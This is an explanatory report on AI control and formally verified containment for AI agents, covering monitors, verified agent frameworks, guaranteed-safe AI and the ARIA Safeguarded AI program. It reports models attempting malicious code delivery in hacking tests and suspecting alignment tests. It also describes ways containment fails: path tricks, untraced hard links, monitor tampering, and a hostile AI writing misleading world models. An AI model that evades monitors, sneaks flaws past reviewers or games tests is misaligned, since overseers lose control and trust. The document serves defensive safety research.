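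Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company that practices control would have someone watching, so the test probably overstates what a model could do there unnoticed. The result is still a reason not to rely on a well-configured network alone to contain such a model. Formally verified software might strengthen the network's boundary, but company insiders could still open it.

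Developers can act on an estimate even when it is inconclusive. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said its early tests could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which includes the ability to carry out new kinds of attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A company that gets such a result should plan the model's isolation as if the model had that ability.

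### How long can control last?

The main argument for control is that developers can use it now. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI systems could plausibly arrive by 2030 and are unsure whether methods with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready by then, so they prefer measures developers can quickly add to existing systems. Control also doesn't require anyone to understand a model's internal computations or determine its goals. Clymer and colleagues rated their example arguments on practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems. Monitoring was among the best, though no argument got full marks on all three.

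Developers also combine control with evidence about the model itself. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists both monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

The objection is that control becomes less dependable as the danger grows, because a more capable agent is harder to review, contain and test. Järviniemi and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also examined the reasons models gave in their written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

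| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
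| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no practical way to succeed, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. The rates rose in OpenAI's later models and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues think growing ability may partly explain the increase.

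Opus 5.5 mostly treated the attack as forbidden or harmful, which is reassuring only if that restraint is real. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, so their low rates may not hold in ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

Shah and colleagues partially answer the objection. They expect AI's abilities to grow without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort, so safeguards need to handle only the next few steps in ability, and developers can improve the safeguards along the way. More capable AI should also improve monitoring.

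But steady progress in a model's skills can produce a sudden change in what it can accomplish. Suppose all 20 steps of an attack must succeed. A model that completes each step 80% of the time succeeds at the whole attack about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), while one that completes each step 99% of the time succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through AISI's network and GPT-6 Astra always did. Developers who measure only whether the whole attack succeeds could get very little warning, so they should also track progress on the separate steps.

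Control is therefore most convincing as a temporary measure with stated limits. The company could claim that Agent 5 is safe to use on the training code this month, with its current tools and compute budget, and repeat the red team's tests before changing any of these. If the red team starts getting flaws past the reviewers, the company should take the agent off the training code until it has better reviewers or another reason to trust the agent.

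## Can software around a model be proved safe without trusting the model?

AI control relies partly on software that restricts what an agent can do, and the incidents of 2026 show that an ordinary mistake can defeat such software. Red teams can test it, but only against the attacks they think of. The seL4 kernel suggests another approach, which is to prove things about the software itself. Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network has good intentions, but the program that carries out its requests is ordinary code, which makes such proofs possible.

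In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied this idea to agentic frameworks, the programs that turn a model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. They verified PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework, and believe theirs is the first such proof for any agentic framework.

### Treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions

Suppose an agent may write files only in a folder called `/reports`. Moon and Varshney's policy restricts where an agent may read, but writing works the same way.

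A typed action is a request in a fixed format. In this example there could be two kinds, write(*path*, *text*) and stop. The model can produce any text, but a parser has to turn it into one of these actions before the software acts on it. A boundary event is what the software then does to the outside world, which is either to write the file or to have no effect. The proof concerns these events rather than the actions the model chooses.

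The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represents the model as a procedure with no body. The only assumption about this procedure is that it returns some action in the allowed format, so the verifier has to check every action the format allows. The proof therefore applies equally to a hostile superintelligence and a random number generator. Moon and Varshney call the model a "havoc oracle" because its action could be any of those allowed.

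Moon and Varshney describe the software twice. The abstract system describes only the permitted behavior. For the folder, it needs one rule: when the model requests a write, write the file if the path is in `/reports`, and otherwise do nothing. The concrete system describes how the software actually works, including its history and step counter. A refinement proof then shows that the concrete system never does anything the abstract system wouldn't. It has three conditions:

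1. The two systems start in matching states.
2. Whenever the concrete system takes a step from a matching state, the abstract system can take a step with the same action. The two steps produce matching events and end in matching states.
3. If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the concrete step obeys the real policy.

The soundness theorem combines this refinement with a proof that the abstract system obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions. Let *s*ᵢ be the software's state before step *i*, *a*ᵢ the action the model chooses, *e*ᵢ the resulting event, and Π the policy. Then, for any model,

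Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step *i*.

The two systems match at the start and each step keeps them matched, so for every run of the software there is an abstract run with exactly the same actions. The abstract run obeys its policy throughout, and the third condition implies that the software does too.

Both systems carry out a request from the model to write `/reports/june.txt`, but the abstract system does nothing when the request is to write `/training/filter.py`. If a bug made the concrete system write that file anyway, no abstract step would match, so the second condition would fail and Dafny would reject the proof before anyone ran the agent.

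### What the proof relies on

Moon and Varshney list their trusted base. The right-hand column below applies each item to the folder.

| Trusted part | How its failure could break the claim |
|---|---|
| Policy | It permits a path outside `/reports` |
| Relations between the abstract and concrete systems | They match a forbidden write with "no effect" |
| Every real effect passes through the interface | The agent can also write files by calling Python directly |
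| Dafny's verifier | It accepts a false proof |
| Dafny's compiler | It produces Python code that behaves differently from the verified code |
| Parser and a small connecting routine | They pass on something that is not a valid action |

The list leaves out the model, its prompts and its training. It also leaves out the Python interpreter, the operating system and the hardware. Moon and Varshney say the theorem does not cover faults in these last three, and they recommend adding a sandbox. But all three belong on the list by the definition of a trusted base, because a fault in any of them could let a forbidden write through. As evidence that sandboxes are fallible, Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw that went unnoticed in Linux for nearly a decade and could give an ordinary user full control. A verified framework running on Linux would be exposed to the same flaw.

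The policy needs especially careful reading. In the published proof, a path is permitted if it starts with the name of the permitted folder. If the code only compares text, the path `/reports/../training/filter.py` passes, although the two dots lead out of `/reports` and the file is in `/training`. To prevent this, other code would have to resolve the path before the check, and the proof would succeed whether or not it did.

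AI models also wrote much of the specification. Moon and Varshney had two Claude models produce the abstract system, the concrete system and the proof. Dafny checks the proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote it, but the policy and the relations are in the trusted base. To keep the models from restating the code as its own specification, Moon and Varshney derived the safety property in a step that had no access to the code. They also required the proof to fail when they removed its substance or planted an error in it.

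These checks missed one problem. Moon and Varshney tried the method on an agent that reads documents from an approved list, but their template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the specification-writing model could see the code, it left the tool-call field empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list then held because no tool calls were recorded. The proof succeeded and every check passed even though no rule restricted which documents the agent could read, so someone trustworthy still has to read the specification.

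### A large verifier or a small checker?

Dafny automates much of the proof by translating a program and its specification into logical formulas and passing them to a solver, usually Z3. Verification took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the framework. But an error in the translation or the solver could make Dafny accept a false claim, and no small core rechecks each step.

Lean has such a core. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean to check rules for security agents, so its trusted base is limited to that core, the definitions and the stated assumptions. Moving the containment proof from Dafny to Lean would replace a long chain of software with a much smaller checker.

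Even with a small checker, a company that executes its policy as a Lean program still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, just as Moon and Varshney rely on the compiler that turns Dafny into Python. The seL4 developers reduced their reliance on the compiler by checking the finished binary. For an agentic framework, a faulty policy or an unguarded path to the outside is probably more dangerous than an error in either toolchain.

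### Harm through a permitted channel

The theorem covers only forbidden effects. An agent that may write in `/reports` can fill the folder with false figures, bad advice or a manipulative letter to the engineer without violating the policy. Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation because detecting them requires interpreting what the text means. They also warn that the guarantee weakens as the interface allows more. An agent that may run any shell command, for example, can do almost anything.

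In the running example, proposing a code change is a permitted action. The company could define an action called propose(*change*) and prove that its software sends every proposal to review and accepts only the version that the monitor and the engineer approved. This would address event *R* in the fault tree, the single point of failure where the repository accepts an unapproved version. The proof would cover every way of bypassing review through the interface, including those a red team never tried.

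The proof would not make the monitor or the engineer less likely to miss the flaw (events *M* and *E*). If Agent 5 proposes a line that discards refusal examples and both reviewers approve it, the verified software will correctly accept it. The new code then runs in the training system, possibly with permissions the agent never had. The proof doesn't cover what the code does there, because the code's effects no longer pass through the agent's interface.

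Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Tether* how often this kind of limit matters, using recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary work or attempt sabotage. They found that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other could be judged only by inspecting content. They give malicious code written to a permitted file, which is what the company fears, as an example of an attack that no formal monitor can stop.

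### Checking tool calls and their effects

Other recent designs also enforce rules outside the model, but at different points, and some check each tool call before it happens. *LEANGUARD* (2026) places a Lean program between the model and its tools. A proof shows that the program's decisions agree with a separate definition of the rules, including rules about the order of events. For example, a rule could require an agent to ask a customer before charging a card.

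In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) use a verified Lean core to enforce permissions that an agent can use up, and they show how easily people can get such a policy wrong. Suppose an agent has two permissions, the first to delete file B once and the second to delete file A once, and the software always uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The change blocks a legitimate task and also lets the agent delete A twice.

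The Lean core of that system is proved, but the Python code that passes tool calls to it is not. The system also doesn't isolate the monitor from arbitrary Python code in the same process, so an agent that could run such code might be able to tamper with the monitor.

Checking a tool call doesn't reveal what a script will do once it runs. Sistla and colleagues therefore run each command in a disposable copy of the file system and record its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. They translate these calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as copying or uploading, and check them against a policy in Lean. The changes become permanent only if the policy permits every action. If an agent copies a confidential inventory into a harmless report, the system treats the report as confidential too and blocks an upload that it would have permitted before the copy.

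One team proved seven properties of their policy for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local network. The proofs assume that system calls are translated correctly into actions, which the team could test but not prove. A red-team agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version, partly because the tracer missed hard links, which give one file two names. After fixes, the rate fell to zero on the ten tasks the team used.

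The system blocked all 344 attacks that it could fully trace, while a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 5 caught 91.6%. The system also blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, about 47 of every 48 blocks would be false alarms. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so the system's detection and false-alarm rates could both be worse on unfamiliar work.

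*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary around a whole virtual machine, and the agent inside can affect the outside world only through file, network and control channels. The monitor can also postpone a decision. Suppose a web page tells an agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so the monitor holds the change and lets the agent continue on a private copy. If the script then tries to send out a secret key, the monitor discards the change.

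A language model decides the uncertain cases by default, but it cannot release anything that a fixed rule forbids. On a standard benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in documents, the monitor reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The benchmark simulates its tools, so the researchers connected the monitor to the simulation instead of the virtual machine. The result is therefore evidence about the monitor's decisions, but it doesn't show whether an agent could escape the virtual machine.

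### Separate kernels, special hardware and signed rules

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, describe their company's authorization program, which runs in a separate process from the agent. The agent will not start if it cannot reach the program, so disabling the program also disables the agent. In a test on a replica of the company's system, the program rejected all 704 attempts by an AI adversary to modify protected components.

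The proof covers much less than the test. In the production code, it covers one small function with twelve possible combinations of inputs, which decides whether to let a request proceed after the program has become unreachable. Dobrin and Chmiel tested but did not prove the code that evaluates policies, signs approvals and keeps the log, and they had not yet commissioned an outside red team.

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, presents a similar program that limits an agent's actions and records them in a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. Zhang calls it a "verified kernel", but gives proof sketches and leaves machine-checked verification to future work. The guarantees do not cover an attacker with full administrator rights. *AgentKernel* (2026) departs furthest from Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small. Its trusted base includes classifiers built from language models,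 and the paper acknowledges that the base is large.

A stronger boundary may need different hardware. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a hypervisor, which is software that runs several separate systems on one machine and keeps them apart, for models that might be catastrophically dangerous. The model would have its own processor cores, with no wiring to the network, to storage or to the hypervisor's memory. To use any device, it would have to leave a request in shared memory for the hypervisor to examine. In an emergency, the operators could cut the cables or destroy the data center.

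Five of seven administrators would have to agree to loosen the restrictions, but three could tighten them. A model would therefore have to win over five people either to gain more freedom or to stop the others from tightening the restrictions. The design also requires trust in the custom chips, the physical safeguards and a misbehavior detector whose workings it does not specify. If that detector were a neural network, the company would again be relying on a part it cannot fully inspect. Mickens and colleagues write that the hypervisor "should be formally verified", but they do not provide a proof.

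*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using cryptography to protect the rules an AI must follow. The AI runs on one device and can send commands only to a controller on another. The controller corrects or drops any command that breaks a rule. Responsible officials sign the rules with private keys kept inside special chips, and developers sign the program that enforces the rules the same way. The controller loads nothing without a valid signature.

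Wang and colleagues prove that only acceptable commands get through, however intelligent the AI is. Most of that conclusion comes from an assumption. If *c* is a command, *s* the current state and *r* the signed rules, they assume that

corrected(*c*, *r*, *s*) is an acceptable command for every *c* and *s*.

The cryptographic part of the proof shows that the controller is running the program and rules that people signed. The signatures show who approved the rules, but not whether the rules are adequate. The proof also assumes that the enforcing program is correct and that the AI cannot attack the hardware.

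In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini planned routes across small maps, and the enforcing program sent back each illegal move until the model proposed a legal one. On the largest maps, the success rate rose from 10% to 100%. This shows that the rules worked on a model that made mistakes, but it is little evidence of how they would work on one trying to break into the controller.

### How the designs meet the three conditions

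Anderson required a reference monitor to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to analyze completely. The entries below are judgments based on each team's description of its design.

| Design | Checks every action | Resists tampering | Small enough to analyze | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | Assumed | Assumed, with help from a sandbox | The framework is, the system beneath it isn't | Every typed action leads only to permitted events |
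| Sistla and colleagues | Tested, with some untraceable channels blocked | Assumed | No, it includes Linux and the tracer | Properties of the policy |
| Shivakumar and colleagues | Assumed | Not against Python code in the same process | Only the Lean core | Decisions of the Lean core, one call at a time |
| Hempel and colleagues | By design, if there are no other channels | Assumed | Assumed | Guarantees argued from the design |
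| Dobrin and Chmiel | By configuration, and tested | Separate process, and tested | Only in part | Refusal when the program is unreachable |
| Zhang | Argued in a proof sketch | Not against an administrator | Not shown | Proof sketches only |
| Mickens and colleagues | By wiring, on paper | By separate hardware, on paper | No, it includes custom chips and a detector | Nothing yet |
| Wang and colleagues | By a separate device | By signatures, if the hardware is safe | The rule program may be, its Linux system isn't | The signed program and rules are the ones that run |

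None of these teams has proved that every action in a real deployment passes through the check. That condition failed in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, which had an open internet connection that a correct proof about the framework would not have closed.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve, because it concerns ordinary code. This is true of the theorem, but a more capable model is more likely to find a way around the interface, as GPT-6 Astra's success against AISI's hardest test network suggests.

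A boundary close to the hardware leaves fewer ways around it, but makes it harder to tell what an action means. Sistla and colleagues could not tell from system calls alone whether a search command had used the secret files it opened, which caused 17 of their 74 false alarms. A boundary at the framework level receives requests with a clear meaning, such as "propose this change", but leaves more of the machine exposed. The company could combine the two by running Agent 5 in a virtual machine whose only outside connection leads to a small, verified program that accepts proposals for review. The agent would have to break out of the virtual machine or find an error in that program or its policy to bypass the review, though it could still try to get a flaw past the reviewers.

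## What must still be trusted when a proof covers effects in the world?

The proofs about agent software cover only the software itself. They can guarantee that Agent 5's change goes through review, but they don't cover what the new code does to the next model. Proving anything about such effects requires a mathematical description of the part of the world where they occur. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research program built around such descriptions.

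### Three parts and their levels of assurance

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The state of the world and an action the AI might take | What could happen next, with probabilities or ranges |
| Safety specification | A possible course of events | Whether it is acceptable, or how probable it may be |
| Verifier | The AI system or its proposed action, the world model and the specification | A proof, a limit on the probability of harm, or no guarantee |

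The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, and its intentions don't need to be trusted if the verifier must approve every action before it takes effect. But the world model then has to cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few. For example, it can list every action a person might plausibly take, and the proof must then hold for all of them.

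Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part in levels, according to how much safety they would provide if they worked. The levels for one part can't be compared with those for another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
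| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can read | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few simple properties | Tests with randomized details |
| 4 | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
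| 5 | None, because the proof holds in every possible world | Written by AI, with people auditing every part | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
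| 9 | | | A proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. For formal proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient, because people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites one written in 300 lines of Python.

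The same small program can check proofs about a medical device, a power grid or number theory, because the rules of logic are the same for every subject. But each of these needs its own world model and specification, and no general program can confirm that they are right.

### An insulin pump with a proof

A simplified, invented example shows where the trust goes. A pump measures a patient's blood glucose and decides how much insulin to give. Too much insulin can lower glucose until the patient loses consciousness. The specification is that glucose never falls below 70 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). The world model makes four assumptions:

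- One unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 to 50 mg/dL.
- The sensor is wrong by at most 10 mg/dL.
- Nothing except insulin lowers glucose.
- The pump knows how much of the insulin it has given is still to take effect.

Let *G* be the true glucose level and *I* the number of units still to take effect. The pump may give a dose of *u* units only if

(sensor reading − 10) − 50 × (*I* + *u*) ≥ 70.

The proof shows that if *G* − 50*I* is at least 70 when the pump starts, it stays at least 70. A new dose can't push it below 70, because the rule allows for the worst case. When *a* units take effect, *G* falls by at most 50*a* and 50*I* falls by exactly 50*a*, so the difference doesn't shrink. Food only raises *G*. Since *I* is never negative, *G* never falls below 70. Any kind of AI could choose the doses within this rule.

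Suppose the sensor reads 200 and no insulin from earlier doses is still active. The true level could be as low as 190, so the largest permitted dose is (190 − 70)/50 = 2.4 units. In the model's worst case, this dose lowers glucose by 120, to exactly 70.

Now suppose the patient has just exercised hard, and each unit lowers glucose by 65. The same dose lowers it by 156, from 190 to 34, which is low enough to cause a seizure. The proof contains no error and the pump followed its rule, but the first assumption was false for this patient.

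The designers could widen the range to 30–75. The largest dose would then be 1.6 units, and the patient who exercised would end up at a safe 86. But a patient whose glucose falls by only 30 per unit would see it drop by 48 instead of 72, so it would stay too high for longer. A more cautious world model can therefore protect more patients while making treatment less effective for some of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system in use for signs that its world model is wrong, and having a trustworthy backup ready to take over. Stopping the pump would not be enough, because the insulin is already in the body. If the monitor detects the fast fall after one unit has taken effect, glucose is at 125, and the remaining 1.4 units will lower it by another 91. The backup has to raise glucose, perhaps by sounding an alarm that tells the patient to eat sugar. The trusted base then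 also includes the monitor, the alarm and the patient.

The guarantee can also include doubt about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A pump that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If ε is one in 100,000, the bound is 99.7% for a day but only about 35% for a year. Because the guarantee is stronger over shorter periods, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest switching a system to a safe mode at the end of each period unless it passes verification again. Someone still has to estimate ε, and data from a year of ordinary days is poor evidence for its value when the patient runs a first marathon.

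### Hardware that demands a proof

A proof protects nobody if the machine will also run without one. Tegmark and Omohundro want to close this gap with proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification, and the machine checks the proof first. Their plan has three steps:

1. AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
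2. AI systems turn these into programs that carry proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of these programs will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify.
3. A global industry standard requires powerful hardware to refuse any program without a suitable proof.

Physical devices such as DNA synthesizers and drones would follow the same principle, with secure hardware that checks a proof or a cryptographic signature before the device acts. A second set of rules would control how the first set can be changed, for example by a vote.

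Under this plan, we no longer have to trust the program's author, but we do have to trust the chip, the factory that made it, and the physical model behind any proof about it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. On some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly accessing one group of cells can flip bits in the cells next to it, which a proof about the program would not cover. One proposed defense is to verify simple sensors, memory and processors first, build larger systems from them, and include sensors that erase secret keys if anyone tampers with the device.

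The number of machines that need such hardware depends on the claim. A data center full of ordinary chips doesn't weaken a guarantee about one protected machine, but it does defeat the claim that no dangerous program can run anywhere. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to achieve something closer to this broader claim.

They would have humans write the specifications, with AI assistance. Some specifications look easy to write, such as the rule that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. But the folder rule in the containment proof also looked easy, and a path containing two dots could get around it.

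### What people had to check in 2026

Mathematics now provides the best working example of an untrusted prover with a small checker. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code.

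Xena warns that readers should test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, because AI systems can exploit weaknesses in whatever standard they have to meet. As of November, nobody had done such testing systematically for OpenAI's papers. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, similarly warns that although Lean has accepted every proof in it with no steps left out, people still have to confirm that the formal statements match the original papers.

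The checker can fail too. Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that can let a checker accept a false proof. Rechecking each proof with a separate program, as is possible for seL4's proofs, reduces this risk.

OpenAI's system proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. A committee of five experts then examined the proof. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported that they were checking whether the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

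On November 25, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. To take an extreme example of a weak theorem, one stating only that some consistent quantum theory exists would be true of a theory whose particles never interact, and Lean would accept the proof. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

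We therefore have to trust Lean, the definitions, and the experts who compared those definitions with the accepted ones, but not the honesty or competence of the AI that found the proof. That is very little to trust for such a difficult theorem.

### Why safety is harder to state than a theorem

The committee could compare OpenAI's definitions with ones that physicists and mathematicians had already agreed on, but there is no such standard for "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and on many other facts about the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. People also disagree about borderline cases.

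The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. This avoids predicting the consequences, but the verifier then needs a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, so interpretability tools, which had seemed unnecessary, would return to the trusted base.

Another option is to replace harm with something measurable, as the pump's designers did with the limit of 70. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The pump's specification has a gap that even a weak optimizer would find. A pump that never gives any insulin satisfies it, although untreated high glucose can also kill. If the designers add an upper limit, they also have to model what the patient eats. Improving the specification can thus require a larger world model.

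Mathematicians also had time to correct their mistake, and nobody had been hurt when the committee found that the formal theorem was too weak. A weak safety specification may be discovered only after the system has done something harmful that the specification permits. A specification for a medical device also has to change with new patients, drugs and uses, whereas a theorem's meaning stays fixed once experts have confirmed it.

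Experts shouldn't be the only ones to decide questions such as how much risk of low glucose is worth accepting for better control of high glucose. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set such limits through collective deliberation. The people affected can at least read and dispute a written specification, which they can't do with preferences hidden in a network's parameters.

It sometimes helps to specify the behavior of the whole system instead of each part. Engineers can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The proof then has to connect that requirement to the camera's output, usually by assuming something about how often the camera is wrong.

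### How much of the world does a proof have to model?

The main objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that proofs apply to symbols, and people can accurately describe very little of the physical world in symbols. Engineers used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification tool checked every state the design could reach. It did not cover the parachute, the weather or the possibility of a defective transistor, and nobody had a proof that the rover would land safely.

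Supporters answer that engineers already rely successfully on models of the physical world. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. An AI could be required to prove that its bridge follows the engineers' rules, and anyone could check that proof without trusting the AI.

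But those rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a structure that satisfied every rule but had a weakness none of them addresses. To prevent this, the rules would have to be complete as well as correct. The record of human engineers is therefore weak evidence about a hostile AI, which is the case these guarantees are meant to cover.

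Proofs about biology are harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that the risk from any DNA sequence an AI designs stays below a set limit. For a new virus, this would require predicting what it does in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, calls the science needed for such proofs "wildly past the state of the art".

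The best reply is to prove something that doesn't require predicting what DNA will do. A synthesizer could refuse every sequence that a biosafety committee has not signed, and its makers would have to prove only that the machine cannot work without a valid signature. This is much more feasible, and it would stop a customer from ordering smallpox. But the proof would show only that the committee approved the DNA, not that the DNA is harmless, so the committee's judgment becomes the most important trusted part.

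A good model also needs accurate data about the present. Google researchers who mapped one cubic millimeter of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, collected 1.4 million gigabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even with perfect physics, we could not determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. But a proof doesn't always need a detailed simulation. The pump's proof covers every patient within a range without describing any of them, much as conservation of energy limits how far a pendulum can swing, so we don't need to track its path. This works when a simple limit is enough to guarantee safety. No one has found a comparable limit for viruses or political persuasion.

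Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate model of the world must be possible. That may be true, but the AI's model could be as unreadable as the rest of its network. A proof of safety also has to cover every plan that could work, not just the one an attacker needs.

The sides come closest to agreeing about what AI can contribute. Skeptics accepted that it would help with proving but doubted that it would help as much with modeling. AI's mathematical results in 2026 confirm the first expectation. They don't test the second, because a mathematical object is fully specified by its definition, whereas a formal model of a patient can be wrong or incomplete.

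Finally, someone has to show that the actual system is the one the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on secure hardware for this. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, still lists as an open problem how to give a regulator or customer good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in front of them.

### What the Safeguarded AI program has delivered

The largest test of these ideas described here is the Safeguarded AI program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed the program when it began in 2024, and Ammann directs it now. It has a budget of £59 million and ends in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped success would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

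That plan has changed a great deal. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had canceled the part of the program that would have developed specialized AI models because it expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The program now focuses on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

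The reasons for the change were mostly strategic. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, powerful models were already openly available, and Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. These reasons don't show that world models can't work. But world models are easiest to write for software, because people designed it, so the change also postpones the hardest test, which is modeling things people didn't design.

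The projects that had already started on physical systems are continuing. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and identified promising uses for AI. It is now working with companies to build and test these applications. Neither ARIA's account nor Ammann's 2026 thesis reports an AI system in use with a proven limit on the physical harm it can cause. So far the program has mainly produced theory, tools under development and prototype applications, and the cybersecurity projects are too recent to judge.

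### Who reviews a world model that an AI wrote?

Writing world models by hand is slow, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write them as readable programs with explicit probabilities. They put the result at assurance level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it rather than on the AI's skill at writing it.

Ammann reaches a similar conclusion about the whole method, writing that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A proof checker will catch a false step in an AI's proof but miss a false assumption about patients. A hostile AI can write a world model that is accurate wherever anyone is likely to test it and wrong in the one situation the AI's plan requires.

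Handing the work to AI can still reduce what people have to trust, provided the world model is much simpler than the system it helps to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the rules of chess, which almost anyone can check, with a program that plays chess well, which hardly anyone can explain. Similarly, a doctor can review the pump's four assumptions in an afternoon, while the network that chooses the doses might have millions of parameters. But a model of the economy or of human physiology could be as hard to review as the AI, and people would then be trusting reviewers who can't do the job instead of trusting the AI.

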